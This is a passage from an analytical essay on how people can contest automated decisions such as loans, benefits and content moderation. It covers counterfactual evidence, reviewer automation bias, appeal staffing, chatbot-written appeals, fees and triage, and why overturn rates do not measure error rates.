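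Freiesleben and colleagues argue for this kind of evidence on the principle that beliefs should take account of everything known. They also offer a proof that an ideal lender makes no more wrong decisions on average when it considers extra facts. The proof works if the threshold is 50 percent but not in general. Suppose Elena's lender approves 100 people who each have an 81 percent chance of repaying, so it is wrong about 19 of them. It then learns something that puts half of them at 79 percent and half at 83 percent. It refuses the 50 people at 79 percent, about 40 of whom would have repaid. It approves the other 50, of whom eight or nine default, so it is now wrong about 48 people.

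A threshold of 80 percent makes sense only if a default costs the lender four times as much as a lost customer. By that measure, extra facts still improve the lender's decisions, though they may lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid. That risk matters less in an appeal, because the lender has already refused the person, and they will mostly submit facts that help their case.

### When a counterfactual is enough

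Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They consider a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't enough to overturn the decision. Under this standard the German applicant should probably get a review, even though the counterfactual doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination, because they can be strong evidence that a decision was discriminatory even when they are weak evidence that it was inaccurate. Suppose a company would have interviewed an applicant called Kenji if he had been white and everything else had been the same. Kenji doesn't have to show that the company misjudged his ability, because it had no right to consider his race. Freiesleben and colleagues set such grounds aside to concentrate on accuracy, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

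Even in a discrimination case, people may need to know more than the counterfactual. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have gotten an interview with different test scores. He would still have had to connect the scores to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work.

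Huang and Grote also point out that many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Kenji might have got the interview with another year of experience, and a company that chooses which counterfactual to send him will prefer that one. Even a letter meant to help him reapply would leave out his race, because he cannot change it. Applicants may also have to test characteristics in combination, since a model that favours white men could reject a woman who isn't white even if changing only her race or only her sex made no difference. Three characteristics with one alternative each give seven combinations to check, and six give 63.

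Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, the applicant will notice the error only if the counterfactual mentions that ratio. Huang and Grote think the bank should show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

But an explanation can help someone work out which missing fact matters. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that this is because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. Without the explanation, he might never have thought to mention his thalassaemia.

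Moreira and colleagues overstate the case when they call explanation necessary, because Elena could correct her file without one. They themselves allow that people can sometimes contest a decision without a full explanation. It would be more accurate to call an explanation a good way to find evidence.

### Testing a decision by changing its inputs

Huang and Grote recommend letting people choose their own counterfactuals and query the model a limited number of times. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right in more detail. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 changed versions of their data and see each one's score, margin of uncertainty and percentile, but not how the model works. The organisation would have to keep the version of the system that made the decision,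 and if it did not, a reviewer would presume in the person's favour.

Stewart proposes four kinds of result that would justify an appeal:

- a change that should not matter reverses the decision;
- it moves the person by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves someone who is already close to the threshold by more than five points;
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

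None of these would reverse the decision automatically, but the organisation would have to justify the difference.

In Stewart's invented example, hiring software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name to Michael Gordon raises the original score to 0.58, which is still too low but might move her up by more than 15 percentile points. Replacing "25 years enterprise" with "extensive full-stack" raises it to 0.64.

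The graduation year is the best evidence because an employer would struggle to defend a preference for younger engineers. The employer could reasonably reply that the two descriptions of her experience mean different things. Stewart accepts this and leaves the question to whoever decides the appeal.

The thresholds are illustrative. Stewart set the 15-point threshold above the random variation expected between inputs that mean the same thing. The estimate of that variation, two to five points, comes from informal testing and, Stewart says, lacks peer-reviewed validation.

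### Do people with evidence win more often?

Freiesleben and colleagues use proofs, and Huang and Grote use invented and real examples. Dignum and colleagues suggest treating an appeal as a formal exchange of arguments but have not tested this with appellants. Only Stewart has data on actual disputes, from 168 court and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Stewart counted settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by regulators among the wins.

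| Access to evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of resolved cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

According to Stewart, the six losses with full access were due to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. People with evidence won 94 percent of the time whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail or not at all. All four people with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

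These figures don't show that access to evidence makes people win. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges are more likely to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs who can do that probably have better cases anyway.

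Very few cases without evidence had been resolved, and at least three of these were claims by Uber or Lyft drivers that failed because of arbitration rules, not a lack of evidence. There are 11 resolved cases without evidence in one table and 13 in another. Stewart's discussion lists a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates as lost despite access to evidence, but the case list records it as having none.

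A better experiment would give some refused applicants their file and a way to test the system, give others only an explanation, and compare how many in each group win their appeals. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

### Secrecy, gaming, cost and expertise

Companies may object that testing reveals trade secrets. Stewart's design withholds the model, but Huang and Grote cite research showing that someone with enough answers from a model can reconstruct it. The 50 queries Stewart allows for each decision would reveal little about a model that uses dozens of facts, but a hundred applicants who pooled theirs would have 5,000. Stewart therefore wants organisations to look for coordinated patterns. Stewart also suggests a limit of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications, which is hard to reconcile with allowing 50 for one decision.

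People might also use the tests to learn what to say. There is little risk of this when Elena corrects her file, because she has to prove that the debt is gone. The risk is greater where nobody checks the answers, and Huang and Grote warn that people who are already well off would be best placed to take advantage. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives or regulators.

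Stewart also cites fair housing testing in the United States, where since 1968 testers have sent in matched applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race. This is a useful precedent for detecting discrimination, but it offers little evidence about gaming, because the testers aren't trying to get the flat and so have no reason to game the process. Organisations could also cheat by making the version they offer for testing fairer than the one they use, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. To counter this, Stewart proposes unannounced audits by regulators.

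Freiesleben and colleagues admit that training many models and considering everyone's extra facts could be expensive. They reply that if an organisation cannot afford to let people contest its decisions, it may be wrong to automate them. Stewart estimates that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of a system. The estimate relies partly on disputes over American credit reports, which number about 8 million a year and cost $5 to $10 each. But checking one entry in a credit report is much simpler than deciding whether a job contract should outweigh a low score.

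The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Someone has to guess which input to change, and to do that Yaojun would have to know about iron, fatigue and his own blood disorder. Huang and Grote suggest getting help from case workers who know the system and have seen earlier challenges. Stewart proposes running a standard set of tests automatically on request and funding services to help with difficult cases. Stewart notes that trained professionals carry out fair housing tests. Checking a file for mistakes requires much less expertise, so organisations could start by showing people the data used to decide their cases.

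## How should an appeal be run, and who should decide it?

Someone with good evidence can still lose an appeal because the notice arrived too late or the reviewer only glanced at the file. An organisation setting up an appeal process has to decide what to tell people, which objections to accept and how people can file them. It also has to decide what happens to the original decision during the appeal, who reviews it, and what it owes people with the same problem who never appealed.

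### Planning for appeals

*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argues for contestability by design, which means making the ability to challenge decisions a requirement at every stage of a system's life instead of adding it afterwards. One practical reason is that appeals depend on records. If a lender has overwritten the model and data it used to refuse an applicant, nobody can later establish whether the refusal was a mistake.

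Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and identified five features that a contestable system should have:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do alone, such as a second system, outside the organisation's control, that checks its decisions and refers disagreements to a person;
- controls that let staff, and sometimes decision subjects, correct or override a decision;
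- explanations of how the system reached a decision and why the organisation considers it a good one;
- a way for people to ask a human to review a decision;
- tools that let outsiders examine the whole system, such as documentation and performance figures.

The framework also includes six practices for the people who build and run the system. They should set limits on it before development begins, involve the people it will affect in its design, test it during development, monitor it after release, train its users and let trusted outside bodies inspect it. Alfrink and colleagues offer all this as a starting point for testing. They don't rank the five features or estimate the cost of each, so an organisation that can't afford them all gets little help in choosing.

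The framework is based on researchers' proposals, and few of those researchers had asked decision subjects what they wanted. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them to imagine that an algorithm proposed by the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The participants wanted help understanding the decision, including a chance to talk to officials and outside advisers. They wanted the city and other people in the same position to support them in contesting it, and they wanted to know who was responsible.

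Much of this is help from other people, which a clearer explanation cannot replace. But the scenario was imaginary, and homeowners with a property to rent out probably find it easier to deal with a city government than most benefit claimants do.

### Notice

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) draws on Australian administrative law, which governs challenges to government decisions. Best practice there is for officials to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond before making it. After the decision, officials send a notice that explains how to ask for a review.

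Asking people for information before deciding against them costs more, because the organisation has to contact everyone it might decide against, not just those who would appeal. It also gives fraudsters time to move money. But it is often the cheapest way to find a missing fact. A letter beforehand would have prevented many of HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions.

Asking only some people for more information would take less work. Karusala and colleagues, who studied land and housing applicants in India and the United States, suggest in *Contestability on the Margins* that an algorithm could do this when a case is close to the decision boundary. The lender would then ask Elena, the invented loan applicant with an estimate of 76 percent against a threshold of 80, for more information instead of refusing her. However, this would miss the people with the worst errors in their files. If the lender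 had confused Elena with a bankrupt person of the same name, her estimate might be 20 percent, and the system would refuse her without asking for more information.

### Grounds and filing

People often can't tell what they are allowed to object to. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, asks whether they should be able to contest the data, the process, or the decision to use an algorithm at all. If a system did exactly what its programmers intended, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could object to the result.

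Narrow grounds make appeals quicker to decide. Checking whether Elena paid off her card debt may take a reviewer only a few minutes. But under narrow grounds, the Dutch parents who had to repay all their childcare benefit could have objected only that an official had misapplied the rule, when the official had applied it correctly. Broad grounds would have let them challenge the rule itself, but a front-line reviewer usually has no power to change it. An organisation could accept both kinds of objection and send those about the rule to someone who can change it, without making the person appealing decide which kind they have.

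Filing an appeal is a barrier even on platforms where it takes only a few clicks. Lyons and colleagues describe a 2018 survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against the removal of their content and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. Some who did appeal complained that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, and others never heard back.

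Tick boxes on an appeal form make appeals easy to sort, but a hospital form would probably have had no box for Yaojun's thalassaemia, the blood disorder that made the model's prediction about him wrong. Free text leaves room for unexpected problems, but it favours people who write well. A reasonable compromise is to show people the data the system used, let them mark what is wrong, and leave space for anything else. Alfrink and colleagues add that people should be able to talk to the decision-maker directly, appoint someone to represent them, and act as a group.

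Advisers can take on some of that work. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a system ask applicants whether they want help and then connect them to a helper, instead of just printing a phone number. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes an interface, designed with social counsellors, for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. Such a tool suits counsellors because someone who sees dozens of flagged claimants can notice patterns that a single claimant could not.

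### While the appeal is pending

An organisation can carry out a decision at once or wait for the result of the appeal. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state cut off welfare payments, because a recipient who lost them by mistake might have nothing to live on. Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing.

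Whether to keep paying people during an appeal depends largely on how often the first decision is right. Suppose an agency wants to stop paying 100 people €200 a month, all of them appeal, and a review takes two months. Suppose also that 59 of them are eligible, the percentage that HMRC confirmed in its exercise. Stopping the payments at once withholds €23,600 from eligible people, while continuing them pays €16,400 to ineligible people. If only ten were eligible, the figures would be €4,000 and €36,000.

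Wrongly stopping payments can do harm that is harder to repair than overpaying. The agency can try to recover money it should not have paid, though it will not get all of it back. It can also pay arrears to a family it wrongly cut off, but that doesn't undo an eviction. This favours continuing payments even when somewhat fewer than half of the appellants are eligible.

Continuing payments also gives people with no case a reason to appeal, because they are paid for as long as the review lasts. An agency can limit this by deciding quickly, or by continuing payments only until the first review. Some decisions can't be put on hold. A lender cannot sensibly lend Elena the money and ask for it back if she loses, and a platform that restores a violent threat during an appeal puts someone else at risk.

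### Do reviewers really review?

Laws on automated decisions often rely on a human to catch mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed requiring agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show evidence that their form of oversight works and to make their case to the public.

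Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce the accuracy of even trained people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 percent.

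The problem may lie with people as well as software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from software or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the childcare benefits scandal, which had just come to light, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

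None of these experiments tested appeals, where the reviewer also hears the other side. But if people defer to any earlier judgement, having a human make the first decision would not solve the problem. It would be better for reviewers to read the appeal and the evidence, and record their own view, before they see the score or the original decision.

### Conditions for a real review

A reviewer who looks only at what the system looked at will probably reach the same result. Alfrink and colleagues stress that a human at the end of the process is a poor safeguard unless they have more information than the system provided. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) gives some evidence of this from online sellers' appeals in which one reviewer had refused reinstatement and a second looked again. The second reviewers often changed the decision because they made checks that the first had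 left out, such as comparing an invoice with a supplier registry. In a sample of 27 cases, those that ended in reinstatement involved an average of 4.9 checks, compared with 2 in the others.

One of these sellers had sold food three months past its expiry date to a customer. The company rejected the seller under a zero-tolerance policy. Over 107 days and three stages, the seller supplied purchase orders, stock records and a warehouse inspection, and a reviewer contacted the supplier. The sale turned out to be the one fault in 4,523 transactions, and the seller won the appeal.

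Reviewers also need the authority to change the decision, in practice as well as on paper. If UnitedHealth managers told staff to keep close to an algorithm's projections, as alleged, those staff had little such authority. For the same reason, reviewers should not have made the original decision, and their pay and targets should not depend on upholding it. An agency that earns money from penalties, as Michigan's did, should probably have someone outside the agency review them.

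An organisation can check whether its reviewers are doing their job by mixing test appeals that should succeed in with the real ones and counting how many of the test appeals the reviewers grant. Airports check baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. Alfrink and colleagues also recommend comparing how well human reviewers and the automated process perform.

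Finally, reviewers need time. Suppose an organisation makes one million automated decisions a year, people appeal 3 percent of them, and each appeal takes 20 minutes. The 30,000 appeals would take 10,000 hours, which requires about six reviewers each working 1,600 hours a year. Staffing needs grow in proportion to both the number of appeals and the time spent on each.

| Appeals a year | Minutes per appeal | Hours | Reviewers |
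|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 20 | 10,000 | About 6 |
| 90,000 | 20 | 30,000 | About 19 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 30,000 | About 19 |
| 90,000 | 60 | 90,000 | About 56 |

If appeals tripled and the organisation hired nobody, reviewers would have less than seven minutes for each appeal. If they still spent 20 minutes on each, the backlog would grow by 60,000 appeals in a year, which is two years' work.

Having people make all one million decisions, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 200 staff. An organisation that saves that much labour has a weak excuse for not paying for six reviewers, or even 19.

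### What people want from a reviewer

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked participants to choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, whether the person affected could take part, and how long the review took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their explanations mentioned dignity and being properly understood, but also the likelihood of a favourable outcome.

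That last reason complicates the result, because appellants can like a process that isn't accurate. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer human reviewers partly because they seem easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. Being open to influence is good in a reviewer if it means listening to new facts, but not if it means that confident or articulate people win more often.

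Involving a human in the first decision may also affect how people see it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city detected illegal holiday lets using either software alone or software with a human. Participants saw the combination as more capable and better intentioned. Those who thought the decision-maker was more capable and honest also found the process fairer.

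Two earlier experiments, including the 2023 loan study, found no significant difference between software alone and software with a human. In both, the human supervised the system or handled only its least certain cases. In a third, where the human weighed the software's advice, the combination seemed fairer, at least for simple tasks. People may care more about what the human does than whether one is there, but there are too few results to be sure.

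### Should software decide appeals?

The main arguments for having software decide appeals are speed and consistency. It could answer most appeals the same day, apply the same criteria to every case, and cope with a sudden tripling of the workload.

Lyons and colleagues raise the objection in *Designing for Contestation* that an algorithmic review might produce the same decision again. This is likely if the same model is run on the same data, but less likely if the person has corrected the data or if a different system reviews the case and can consider evidence that the first one ignored.

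Some scholars whose work Alfrink and colleagues review raise the deeper objection that contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments, and that software can explain how it reached a decision but not why the decision is justified. Language models have weakened this objection because they can write plausible justifications. But nobody is answerable for a justification that no human has read, and someone who objects to the rule itself would still not reach anyone able to change it.

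Du and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon, built a system that uses a language model and a collection of past cases to predict what the second reviewer would decide in sellers' appeals. The system sets out why the first reviewer rejected the seller, finds similar cases, identifies which checks persuaded earlier second reviewers, and looks for evidence of those checks in the new file. It can recommend reinstatement or rejection, or request a particular missing item, such as an original invoice.

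The company began using the system on live appeals in January 2026. The figures that Du and colleagues report for its first 136 cases, taken together, imply these results:

| Human second reviewer's decision | Cases | System agreed | System disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate the seller | 48 | 47 | Rejected 1 |
| Reject the appeal | 87 | 84 | Asked for more information in 3 |
| Ask for more information | 1 | 1 | None |

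The system agreed with the human in 132 cases, or 97.1 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 96.3 percent, which would be 131.) It never recommended reinstating a seller whom the human rejected. In three of the four disagreements, the system may have correctly recognized that it lacked information, as Du and colleagues say of all four. In the other, it rejected a seller whom the human reinstated, which is the mistake an appeal is supposed to correct.

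The result is promising but limited. With only 47 recommended reinstatements, the system could have a true error rate of up to about 6 percent and still have made no errors. The comparison also measures agreement with the second reviewers, so any mistake the system shared with them counted as correct. One human reviewer had already examined each appeal, and the system could read that reviewer's notes, so the results don't show how well it would handle an appeal that nobody had examined.

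The earlier test on past cases is weaker. Of its 27 cases, 19 had ended in reinstatement, compared with about a third of the live ones. A plain language model scored 70.8 percent, hardly better than reinstating everyone, and the full system scored 95.8 percent. These percentages match 17 and 23 cases out of 24 but no whole number out of 27, so Du and colleagues apparently left three cases out of the scores. The full system's advantage is six cases.

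An organisation could use such a system to grant appeals but never to reject them. In the live cases, this would have settled 47 appeals immediately and left 89 for human reviewers, including the one that the system wrongly rejected. Appellants would lose little, since a human would see every appeal that the system did not grant. However, people might learn to write appeals that the system accepts, so the organisation would need to check a random sample of the automatically granted appeals.

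### Reasons and escalation

A reviewer who upholds a decision should answer the objection the person made. In Australia, a person with the right to appeal can ask for a statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. If Elena's lender upheld its refusal, it should tell her that it had removed the old card debt, that her estimate was now 78 percent, and that the new job contract did not count because it had a six-month trial period. She could then dispute the point about the trial period, which she couldn't do if the lender told her only that it had "carefully reviewed" her case.

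Writing such a letter might add ten minutes to a 20-minute review, which would mean three more reviewers in the example above. But it would also make reviewers read the objection, since they would have to answer it in writing.

The next step is usually review by an outside body. Lyons and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside review in Australia. In a merits review, the reviewer reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace the decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and if it wasn't, can send the case back to the original decision-maker. Elena would need a merits review, because a lender can follow a lawful process and still be wrong about her.

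Starting with internal review is cheaper and faster, but it adds a stage at which people can give up. Automatically forwarding every upheld decision to an outside body, as Medicare Advantage does, avoids this but is expensive. If the organisation with 30,000 appeals upheld its original decision in 60 percent of them, the outside body would get 18,000 cases. At an hour each, it would need 11 reviewers, almost twice as many as the organisation itself needs. Automatic forwarding makes most sense where a wrong decision does serious harm, such as denying medical care.

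### Correcting cases that nobody appealed

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should record what went wrong. A mistake about one person's card debt probably affects only that person, but Michigan's mistake of averaging wages affected everyone whose earnings the agency averaged. The agency could have searched its records for them after the first successful appeal.

This works only if the organisation kept the right records. Alfrink and colleagues recommend recording the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules for each decision. From these records, staff could list every decision in which the faulty step made a difference. They could then rerun those decisions without the fault or, where the faulty step supplied the only evidence, reverse them.

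Reopening cases individually is slow. At 20 minutes each, the 62,784 penalties that Michigan reviewed would take 13 people a year. Bulk reversal is cheaper and quicker, but it also benefits some people whom the agency could have penalised on other evidence. That seems acceptable when the organisation is at fault.

The search may also turn up people who benefited from the fault. Reopening their cases would let one person's successful appeal take away a stranger's loan or benefit, which might discourage people who know each other from appealing. An organisation can usually correct the fault in future decisions and leave these people's past decisions unchanged.

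An organisation might not look for similar cases unless it is required to. Researchers cited by Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment with others' and find people affected in the same way. The published appeals would need to conceal people's identities, which is difficult in a small town or an unusual case. Lyons and colleagues note that in Australia a body such as the ombudsman can investigate systemic problems that no individual case would reveal.

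### Appeals written with chatbots

Chatbots have made it much easier to write an appeal. The best evidence of their effect comes from complaints about financial companies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 people had used language models to help write about 18 percent of the text in these complaints.

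Help from a language model may also improve people's chances. In *Enhancing Human Persuasion With Large Language Models*, Shin and Kim found that companies were more likely to offer relief when a complaint appeared to have been written with a language model. People who use chatbots may differ from other complainants in other ways, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. But Shin and Kim's experiments also supported the idea that the models made complaints more persuasive.

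Both results concern complaints about companies, and neither measures how many extra complaints people sent or how much longer staff took to handle them. The effect on appeals against automated decisions, and on the people who review them, therefore still has to be largely inferred.

If chatbots tripled the number of appeals, the organisation in the example would need 19 reviewers instead of six. Whether that is a problem depends on who the new appellants are. Some would be people with good cases who had been put off by the writing, such as those who told Karusala and colleagues that they could not speak well. Reviewing their appeals is necessary to correct the organisation's own mistakes. Others would have weak cases and would appeal because it takes them only a minute, though a reviewer would still need 20 minutes for each appeal.

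Reviewers can no longer assume that someone put effort into a fluent, detailed letter. A chatbot may also pad an appeal with irrelevant arguments or invent a legal rule, which the reviewer then has to check. It would be better to ask for facts and documents, such as a bank statement showing whether Elena paid her card debt, than for arguments that a chatbot can write. A form that asks which entry is wrong and requests proof also takes less time to review than three pages of argument. The form would have to allow for people who have no documents, or it would exclude some of the people chatbots help.

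### Fees, limits and triage

Charging for appeals reduces their number, but the fee may deter people with strong cases. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims in 2013, partly to discourage weak ones. Claims fell by about two-thirds or more. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful and observed that the proportion of successful claims had fallen since their introduction, which suggests that the fees had not deterred mainly weak claims.

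Suppose an appeal has an even chance of recovering €100 and the fee is €50. If the fee is not refundable, the average gain is zero, so even someone with a reasonable case has no financial reason to appeal. If the organisation refunds the fee to people who win, the average gain is €25. But a refund does not help someone who doesn't have €50 today, which is common among people who have just lost a benefit.

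Deadlines and caps on the number of appeals have similar effects. A short deadline clears cases quickly but excludes people who are ill, move often or need to find an adviser. A cap stops the most persistent abusers but can also block someone whom a faulty system keeps refusing. Platforms that suspend users for unfounded complaints run the same risk.

Requiring a little more work from people who appeal can screen appeals more selectively than charging a fee. Atreja and colleagues (2024) tested such a requirement in *AppealMod*, a four-month field experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. The system asked banned users for more information before their appeals reached the volunteer moderators. Many users gave up, so the moderators saw about 30 percent of the appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in a comparison group without the extra step.

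This suggests that most of the people who dropped out had weak cases, or at least cases the moderators would have rejected. Adding a question may not work as well for benefits, where an extra form can make a claimant with a strong case give up. It may also become less effective as chatbots learn to fill in the forms, unless the question asks for something only the person appealing has.

An organisation can also triage appeals, or decide which to review first. Ranking them by their predicted chance of success helps the most people soonest, but a model trained on past results would give low priority to the kinds of appeal that reviewers used to reject, even if the reviewers had been wrong. Ranking by potential harm is safer. It would put an appeal about rent money or hospital care ahead of one about a deleted comment, and a maximum waiting time would ensure that less urgent appeals are still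 reviewed.

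## What do appeal results reveal about a system's error rate?

Appeal results can show that a system made at least a certain number of mistakes, but estimating the total requires a random sample of its decisions. The overturn rate does not show how often the system is wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal and reviewers differ in how willing they are to change them.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

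Suppose an agency refuses a large number of applications, and a share e of the refusals are wrong. Wrongly refused people appeal at the rate a₁ and rightly refused people at the rate a₂. An appeal succeeds with probability r₁ if the refusal was wrong and r₂ if it was right. (r₂ is above zero because reviewers make mistakes too.) Then:

overturn rate = (e × a₁ × r₁ + (1 − e) × a₂ × r₂) ÷ (e × a₁ + (1 − e) × a₂)

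The numerator is the share of all refusals that reviewers reverse, and the denominator is the share that people appeal.

Suppose the agency makes 100,000 refusals and 5 percent of them are wrong. Of the 5,000 wrongly refused people, 20 percent appeal and 90 percent of those win, which makes 1,000 appeals and 900 reversals. Of the 95,000 rightly refused people, 2 percent appeal and 5 percent of those win, which adds 1,900 appeals and 95 reversals. Reviewers therefore reverse 995 of 2,900 appealed refusals, an overturn rate of about 34 percent, which is almost seven times the error rate.

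Suppose that appealing becomes easier, and 4 percent of rightly refused people appeal instead of 2 percent. The overturn rate falls to about 23 percent, even though the agency has made the same mistakes. The table shows this and two other changes.

| What changes | Error rate | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 2,900 | 995 | 34% |
| Rightly refused people appeal at 4% instead of 2% | 5% | 4,800 | 1,090 | 23% |
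| Reviewers reverse 45% of the wrong refusals they see instead of 90% | 5% | 2,900 | 545 | 19% |
| Errors double, but wrongly refused people appeal at 10% instead of 20% | 10% | 2,800 | 990 | 35% |

The last row is the most worrying, because an agency that introduced a worse model and shortened its appeal deadline in the same month could double its errors with little change in its overturn rate.

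The agency can't solve the formula for e, because it knows only how many people appealed and how many won, and the formula has five unknowns. It could measure r₁ and r₂ by giving reviewers test appeals with known answers, and then work out that about 1,000 of the 2,900 people who appealed had been wrongly refused. But it still wouldn't know how many of the 97,100 who did not appeal had been wrongly refused. In the example the number is 4,000, but the appeal records would look the same if it were zero or 50,000.

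Appeal figures are sometimes used to detect changes in a system's error rate rather than to measure it. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* considers whether a spike in Meta's enforcement actions meant that the company was removing more innocent posts. If so, more users might be expected to appeal, but the number of appeals appears to have stayed steady, so the article also looks at how many succeeded. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but it is conclusive only if users' readiness to appeal and reviewers' standards stayed the same, which outsiders usually can't determine.

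### Reversals as a minimum number of errors

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, makes a more modest use of appeal results in content moderation. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, it concedes that the removal was wrong, so there must be at least as many wrong removals as reversals.

The number of errors found through appeals is a minimum for the system's total, whoever appeals. If only determined or well-informed users appeal, the true number may be far higher, but it can't be lower. Selection bias ruins an estimate of the total because the estimate depends on the people who appealed resembling those who didn't, but the minimum holds without that assumption.

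Some reversals don't show that the original decision was wrong, because the reviewer made a mistake or restored a post as a goodwill gesture. If R is the number of reversals and ε is the share of this kind, the number of wrong decisions is at least (1 − ε) × R. In the example above, 95 of the 995 reversals were mistaken, so the minimum is 900 wrong refusals, compared with a true number of 5,000.

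The minimum becomes useful when an organisation has declared an error budget, meaning the largest share of wrong decisions it will accept. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a platform that makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3 percent. The budget allows 30,000 wrong removals, so the platform has missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2 percent, undid correct removals.

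Users in the EU have at least six months to complain, but a bad result can appear much sooner, before every appeal has arrived. The platform would pass 30,000 reversals when about 64 percent of the eventual total had come in, and one heading for 150,000 would pass that number at 20 percent.

### What the minimum depends on

Agarwal and colleagues set out six assumptions:

- every reversal concerns a removal in the group that the platform is counting;
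- each reversal concerns a different removal;
- the reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same policy, as strictly, as the original decision did;
- a reversal shows that the removal was wrong by the platform's own standard, apart from the share ε;
- the error budget applies to this group of removals, and the platform fixed it before seeing the results;
- if the platform also uses an audit, it chose the sample without regard to who appealed, and the stated margin of error is reliable.

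When appeal results are used to estimate an error rate, the assumption most likely to fail is that the reversals belong to the decisions being measured. A platform's log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after the platform withdrew a faulty model. Agarwal and colleagues advise checking for such a mismatch before blaming the quality of the decisions. Dates can cause the same problem, because some reversals made in March concern removals made in February.

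The EU's public figures on reversals and moderation decisions do not give a valid minimum for platforms' error rate. The largest platforms reversed about 17.7 million decisions in the second half of 2025, and the eight largest social media platforms reported 630 million moderation decisions to the EU's database. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.8 percent, but the reversals include decisions about shopping listings and decisions to leave posts up, which are not among the 630 million.

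The third assumption limits the method mostly to cases where a reviewer looks again at the same material, such as a post. Many successful Medicare Advantage appeals probably included a document that the insurer had not seen. Those denials may have been reasonable when the insurer made them, so counting the reversals as errors would overstate the minimum.

"Wrong" here also means wrong by the organisation's own rules. The Dutch tax administration could easily have passed the check because its repayment demands followed its own rule. If the software and the reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the reviewers will reverse few decisions and the minimum will be low.

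### Why a clean result proves nothing

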